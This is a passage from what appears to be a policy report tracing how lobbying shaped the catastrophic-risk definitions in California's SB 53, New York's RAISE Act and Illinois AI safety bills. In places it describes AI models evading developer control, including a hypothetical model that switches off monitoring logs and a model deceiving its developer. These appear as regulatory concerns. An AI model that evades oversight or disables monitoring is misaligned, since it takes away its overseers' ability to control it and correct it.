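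Chamber of Progress complained that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and called evasion of human control one of several "highly abstract risks". Part of its letter seems to describe a different text. The letter quoted the definition as covering harm that a model was "materially likely" to cause, and criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs. Neither was in the July 8 definitions, which referred to a material contribution and measured computing power in operations.

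The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, wrote to Newsom on August 12 to ask him to veto five AI bills, including SB 53. It criticized measuring computing power by cost, which SB 53 did not do. It called the definition of catastrophic risk "vague and overly broad" but suggested no other wording. It objected mainly to the outside audits, which were gone from the bill by September 5.

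### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The largest developers said little on the record about the definition. The San Francisco Public Press reported that OpenAI wrote to Newsom that California should treat companies that follow federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists OpenAI among the bill's opponents, along with business groups that wanted national rules instead.

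OpenAI's proposal could have changed which dangers counted, because each framework has its own definition. OpenAI was not objecting to any particular danger. It had already committed to signing the EU Code, whose item on cyber offence covers models that enable attacks by other people. If California had accepted the Code in place of its own rules, developers would have had to consider the human-led attack on the payment company. In that respect, the definition would have been broader than the one California adopted.

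The September text contains a much narrower version of this idea. It lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own if the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter. The provision, which was not in the July texts, does not extend to international frameworks or to the rest of the law. There is no public evidence that the drafters added it because of OpenAI.

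Google took no public position on the bill. Meta was focusing on elections and had launched a political action committee to resist AI regulation. The law would apply to both companies and to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position. Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. The companies may have been content with the narrowed text, preferred to let trade associations oppose the bill, or thought that fighting a transparency law directly would look bad. Nothing in the public record makes one of these explanations more likely than the others.

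### Dangerous models from smaller developers

CalChamber's coalition took one position that would have widened SB 53. It argued in both letters that the bill should focus on a model's risk, not its developer's size, because small companies can build dangerous models too. It gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The coalition had made the same point against SB 1047 in 2024, without asking legislators to cover small models. In September 2025 it came much closer to asking, writing that SB 53 failed to address "the very real risks" from such models by leaving them out.

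The Working Group supported the coalition on this. It had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics, partly because they might miss small but influential companies. One of the committee's own examples also supports the coalition's position. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. No version of SB 53 would have covered that specialized system, however, because the bill applied only to models designed for general use.

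The drafters instead raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Developers above the computing threshold with less revenue still had to report critical incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but they did not have to publish a safety framework. Wiener told Dixon that he did not want to place the same obligations on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI.

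In July the coalition had also written that the bill should not "capture all big foundational models". A test based only on risk would have covered some additional small developers and exempted some large ones, which had most of the money at stake. It would also have been difficult to apply, because a developer would have to test a model for dangerous abilities before it could know whether the law required any testing. A computing threshold is crude, but a developer can usually tell in advance whether it will cross it.

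### Anthropic's support

Anthropic was the only major developer to support SB 53 publicly. It was not among the registered supporters in July but appeared on the list in September, after the cuts.

In its letter, Anthropic wrote that it would have preferred federal rules, but supported the bill because AI would advance too fast to wait for agreement in Washington. It liked that the bill required disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047. It also wrote that it and other leading developers already did most of what the bill required. It argued that without a law holding them all to the same standard, companies with ever more powerful models might be tempted to cut back their safety programs to compete.

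Readers may see this last argument as sincere or self-interested, and it may well be both. As one expert in Wei and colleagues' study had observed, a law that codifies a company's existing practice puts little burden on that company. But this was also true of Google and OpenAI, whose practices Anthropic described as similar, and neither endorsed the bill.

In its letter, Anthropic did not discuss the cyberattack item or any other part of the list. It described catastrophic risks only as those that could foreseeably and materially contribute to mass casualties or substantial financial damage. By then, SB 53 included both changes to the list of harms that Anthropic had sought in 2024 and legislators had refused. The bill had no catch-all clause (already absent on July 8), and it excluded lawful federal activity.

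There is clearer evidence that Anthropic influenced which developers the bill covered. On July 7 the company published a proposal for transparency rules that mentioned annual revenue of $100 million as a possible threshold. Nine days later the committee's amendments used the same figure, and staff named Anthropic's proposal as a recent source for it. Few of the changes to SB 53 have such a clear origin. Mebust also said that Anthropic had given Wiener's office technical assistance, but did not say on which provisions.

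### Who negotiated the cuts

The September committee analysis listed the definitions among the parts that legislators had narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, and that Wiener had talked to TechNet. When the newspaper asked who had been involved in particular edits and why, a spokesperson for Wiener replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions". Wiener said in an interview on September 17 that he could not recall many of the details.

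The governor's office may have been the most important participant. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so Wiener had good reason to accept what the administration wanted. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group and one of the bill's sponsors, testified that the last amendments came from negotiations with the administration and other stakeholders. The administration's role makes the industry's influence harder to measure. The coalition could have persuaded Wiener directly or through Newsom's staff, and the staff could also have reached some of the same conclusions on their own.

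The evidence that industry influenced the definition is stronger for SB 53 than for SB 1047. The coalition made specific requests, most of them led to changes within eight weeks, and a legislative committee wrote that the changes responded to the bill's opponents. No record shows who proposed the phrase "no meaningful human oversight", which narrowed the list more than any other.

The sponsors accepted the result, at least in public. On August 7, Encode (2025) and other organizations had written in support of the July 17 version, which still included the audits and the broader definitions. In September, Billen told the committee that the amendments addressed "good faith concerns" and brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations. That is a fair description of the exclusion for public information, but not of the removal of the audits, which committee staff had said were in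 line with the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Woodside regretted the loss of the reports on stolen weights but still valued the law as "evidence-generating policy" that could show legislators where stricter rules were needed.

The Assembly passed the bill 57–7 on September 12, and the Senate approved the amended version 29–8 the next day.

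## State and federal bills after SB 53, late 2025 to December 2026

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had yet to sign or veto the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which the state legislature had passed in June. That bill defined catastrophic risk differently. By July 2026, New York and Illinois had both adopted California's definition almost word for word. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, supported both states' laws.

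### New York's first definition

The RAISE Act as passed barred large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to come about either through a CBRN weapon or through conduct by the model, with "no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime if a human did it.

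The definition in New York's bill had no separate item for cyberattacks, so it covered an attack only if the model carried it out more or less alone. It would not have covered an attack on a payment company in which a gang directed the model, nor does SB 53.

The bill introduced in the New York State Senate originally said "limited human intervention". SB 53 still used that phrase in July 2025, when the California Chamber of Commerce coalition attacked it. New York's legislators had replaced "limited" with "no meaningful" by mid-June, almost three months before California's drafters made a similar change. California's drafters may therefore have borrowed the most important narrowing of their definition from New York. That possibility weakens the case that the coalition's letter led to the change, although the letter may have prompted the drafters to look for other wording.

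The definition also omitted loss of control, but other provisions of the bill addressed it. Developers had to test whether a model could evade control in a way that made critical harm more likely. They also had to report the escape or theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk.

### The requests to Hochul

Trade associations mostly asked Hochul to veto the bill and did not propose a different definition. On June 17, 2025, CCIA (2025) objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for what third parties did with their models. It also said the bill would eliminate the legal protections developers use to manage this risk. The text the legislature passed had no such provision and expressly let a developer argue that someone else was responsible, so CCIA may have been describing an earlier version.

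Hedger (2025) made the same case for NetChoice on the same day in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, comparing AI developers to carmakers whose customers speed. The letter said that developers would be held responsible for "unforeseen, creative misuses". But the bill counted harm by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. NetChoice had a stronger objection to words such as "unreasonable" and "appropriately", which the bill did not define. It did not dispute the listed dangers, though it had called them "entirely theoretical" in its letter about SB 1047.

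Both associations had also signed a joint letter to legislators, along with BSA, Chamber of Progress and others, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The letter argued for regulating "specific misuse of AI" instead of general-purpose models. Much of it attacked yearly independent audits, which were dropped from the bill before it passed. The AI Alliance (2025) again focused on the burden for open-source developers.

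Anthropic's criticism focused more on the bill's definitions. Its co-founder Jack Clark said that some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill was a "real risk to smaller companies", as Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported. Clark singled out the term "safety incident" and the 72-hour deadline, which could lead companies to report many things that did not matter. Anthropic had also objected to a 72-hour deadline in California in 2024, asking for 15 days instead.

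CCIA's call for a veto of the RAISE Act is harder to reconcile with what it said in California. It belonged to the coalition that complained in September 2025 that SB 53 ignored dangerous models from smaller developers, such as DeepSeek. The RAISE Act tried to address this by covering models trained on the output of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if the computing power cost more than $5 million. According to Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, the provision was there to keep companies like DeepSeek within the rules. CCIA did not mention it when calling for the veto. The provision might not have worked as intended, because the Act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for frontier models.

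### The switch to California's wording

In December 2025, Hochul proposed to replace the whole bill with the text of SB 53, with minimal changes. Legislators negotiated some of their own provisions back in, and she signed the act on December 19 on the understanding that they would amend it in the new year. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its two sponsors, introduced the amendments on January 8. The table compares the definition in the June bill with the one in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

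| Part of the definition | June 2025 | 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more people | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Number of events | No limit stated | Single incident |
| Link between model and harm | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" |
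| CBRN weapons | Creation or use of one | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | Only as a crime by the model | Named, but only with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Other crimes by the model | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Loss of control | Not in the definition | Evading the control of the developer or user |
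| Exclusions | Harm by another person, unless foreseeable and preventable | Public information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |

The right-hand column matches SB 53. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also concludes that the two laws define catastrophic risk the same way.

The new definition is broader than the old one in some ways. It has a lower casualty threshold, and it covers a model that escapes its developer's control and causes a disaster without committing a crime. But because it adopts California's short list of crimes, it leaves out some harms that the June bill included, such as large-scale arson by a model acting alone on its user's instructions.

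The amendments narrowed incident reporting much more clearly, by adopting SB 53's list of reportable incidents. This addressed much of Clark's complaint that "safety incident" was too broad. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, which Clark had also complained about. Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators also kept the duty to report when a developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. The amendments removed the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and the clause on distillation.

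### Why Hochul chose SB 53's text

The opponents of June 2025 wanted to stop the bill, and they could not have asked for this definition because California's drafters had not finished it. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the governor's version would remove key provisions the industry opposed. That is good evidence that the industry benefited from the rewrite as a whole, but weaker evidence that any company wanted the new list of dangers.

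Lapowsky's anonymous sources said that Hochul went further than the state's tech lobby. They said the trade group Tech:NYC had indicated during negotiations that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. The sources did not say which language, and the group declined to comment. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

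Hochul gave a similar reason, saying that the law created a "unified benchmark" for the two states while the federal government lagged behind. President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws that same month, using federal lawsuits and broadband funding to pressure states. If Hochul expected a fight with Washington, she had some reason to support a text that another large state had already enacted.

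Money may have mattered too. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, had more than $100 million for campaigns nationwide. The San Francisco Public Press reported that it donated to Hochul's reelection bid and publicly attacked one of the act's authors. Its advertisement against Assembly Member Alex Bores, the act's other sponsor, called the bill part of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Copying SB 53 largely answered that complaint about differences between states.

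One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the committee had scared Governor Hochul. But Bores, who was on the other side, had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul. Her spokesperson said donations did not affect her decisions.

Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the signed act. This was a change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 three months earlier. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said a single federal standard would still be best, but that New York and California together were "a big step in the right direction".

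OpenAI already had to comply with SB 53, so a New York law with the same definition required hardly any new risk assessment, while one with its own definition would have required a separate assessment. OpenAI's support shows that it preferred one definition to two, though it may still have thought that definition too broad or too narrow.

### A liability shield in Illinois

In Illinois, OpenAI supported a definition of critical harm that would have limited what developers could be sued for. The definition appears in SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on February 4, 2026. It is nearly the same as the one in New York's June bill: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, caused by a CBRN weapon or by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention. The Illinois bill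 covers slightly more crimes because it includes those that require only negligence.

SB 3444 would give developers conditional immunity for harms that met this definition, which New York had used to decide what they must prevent. A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol.

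This reverses a developer's interest in the wording, because a broad definition means more work for developers in California and New York but would have meant more protection under SB 3444. Legislators usually set a harm threshold so that the worst cases get the strictest treatment, but this one would have treated them more leniently. If a developer carelessly released a model that helped someone make a nerve agent, and the attack seriously injured 80 people, the victims could sue the developer for negligence under ordinary law, but if it seriously injured 120, the developer could claim immunity.

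The conditions were easy to meet for a company that already published its safety work. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements, complying with another state's similar law, or letting a federal agency evaluate its models for risks such as cyber and biological threats. OpenAI had signed the EU Code and was subject to SB 53.

PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support as a notable shift from defending itself against restrictive bills to backing a permissive one. Although this tactic was new, most of the bill's content was not, since SB 3444 included versions of two requests OpenAI had made in 2025: protection from liability and recognition of federal or international frameworks. The bill would also have lapsed once federal rules covered the same issues.

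Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). He exaggerated, since a developer would still have been liable if it was reckless or if its model did less damage. But recklessness is hard to prove. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous, and that the bill set the bar "very low". Anthropic's opposition is also consistent with its position in 2024, when it accepted that developers should share liability for some catastrophes.

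OpenAI replied that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. The bill gave developers a reason to publish and follow a protocol, because they would otherwise lose the shield, but it had no penalty for a developer that chose not to publish one.

The bill stalled. On May 22, 2026, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

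### The definition Illinois enacted

Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, on July 6. It made Illinois the third state with safety and reporting duties for large AI developers and the first to require yearly audits by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's.

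The Springfield Business Journal reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Within a few months, OpenAI had backed two Illinois bills with different thresholds, and the enacted one did not give it a shield comparable to the other's. OpenAI apparently cared less about the number of deaths in the definition than about the definition's consequences and whether the rules matched those elsewhere.

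*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that other companies and their associations fought the Illinois bill. In committee on May 20, TechNet objected that the audits would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This objection concerned who would check a developer's work, whereas in California the year before, TechNet had belonged to the coalition that attacked SB 53's definitions line by line.

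Officials in California, New York and Illinois will separately apply laws that use the same words. Because the wording doesn't define "meaningful" human oversight, the same cyberattack could be covered in one state but not in another. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. An official California interpretation of "meaningful" would be an obvious starting point for New York and Illinois.

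### Child safety and models inside the company

In one case, Anthropic did support a bill covering a wider range of harms: Illinois's SB 3261, which it backed before SB 315 became law. Munis reports that SB 3261 combined a catastrophic risk threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries with child safety rules. The bill would have required developers to publish a child protection plan and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress.

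This part of the bill would have applied to harm to a single child, so it did not address catastrophic risk. Anthropic's support for SB 3261 is consistent with its objection to SB 1047's catch-all clause, because a developer can accept a broader law that specifies the harms it adds. But the support shows that Anthropic was willing to have one statute cover both catastrophic risk and everyday harm, which no large developer had proposed for SB 1047 or SB 53.

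The state laws also address risks from models that developers use only internally, although the laws' definitions hardly mention these risks. In California and New York, a large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must normally send the state a summary of its assessments every three months.

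The duty to report actual incidents is much weaker. For example, a developer should have a plan for what to do if a model running its experiments switches off the logs that engineers use to monitor it. But these laws require the developer to report the event only if the loss of control kills or injures someone, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

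Neither California nor New York lists automated AI research as a risk category. The EU Code mentions it as a possible cause of loss of control, so a developer that signed the Code still has to consider it for Europe.

New York has a better mechanism than California for adding such a danger later. From 2028, its new AI office must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the act, which could include changes to the list of risks. California's Department of Technology will also make yearly recommendations, starting by 2027, but only about which models and developers the law should cover.

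### Federal drafts

A federal law could make all three state definitions irrelevant. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), an AI safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

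SB 53 is an obvious source for a federal definition. People had floated it as a national model by December 2025, as Lapowsky reported. OpenAI moved in that direction in April 2026, when it told Munis that it hoped the state laws would "inform a national framework", though it did not say that Congress should copy the definition. OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state rules in return for voluntary testing. Both statements fit its long-standing preference for federal rules, but a framework modeled on the state laws would be compulsory.

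Senate negotiators went further in September 2026. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). California's drafters wrote SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk for a disclosure law, where a gap means that a developer publishes less, and the same gap would be more serious in a law that lets officials stop a release. Suppose a new model makes amateur hackers as effective as a military cyber unit, but only while they direct it. If Congress copied SB 53's definition and limited the blocking power to catastrophic risk, the model's usefulness to those hackers would not be grounds for blocking it.
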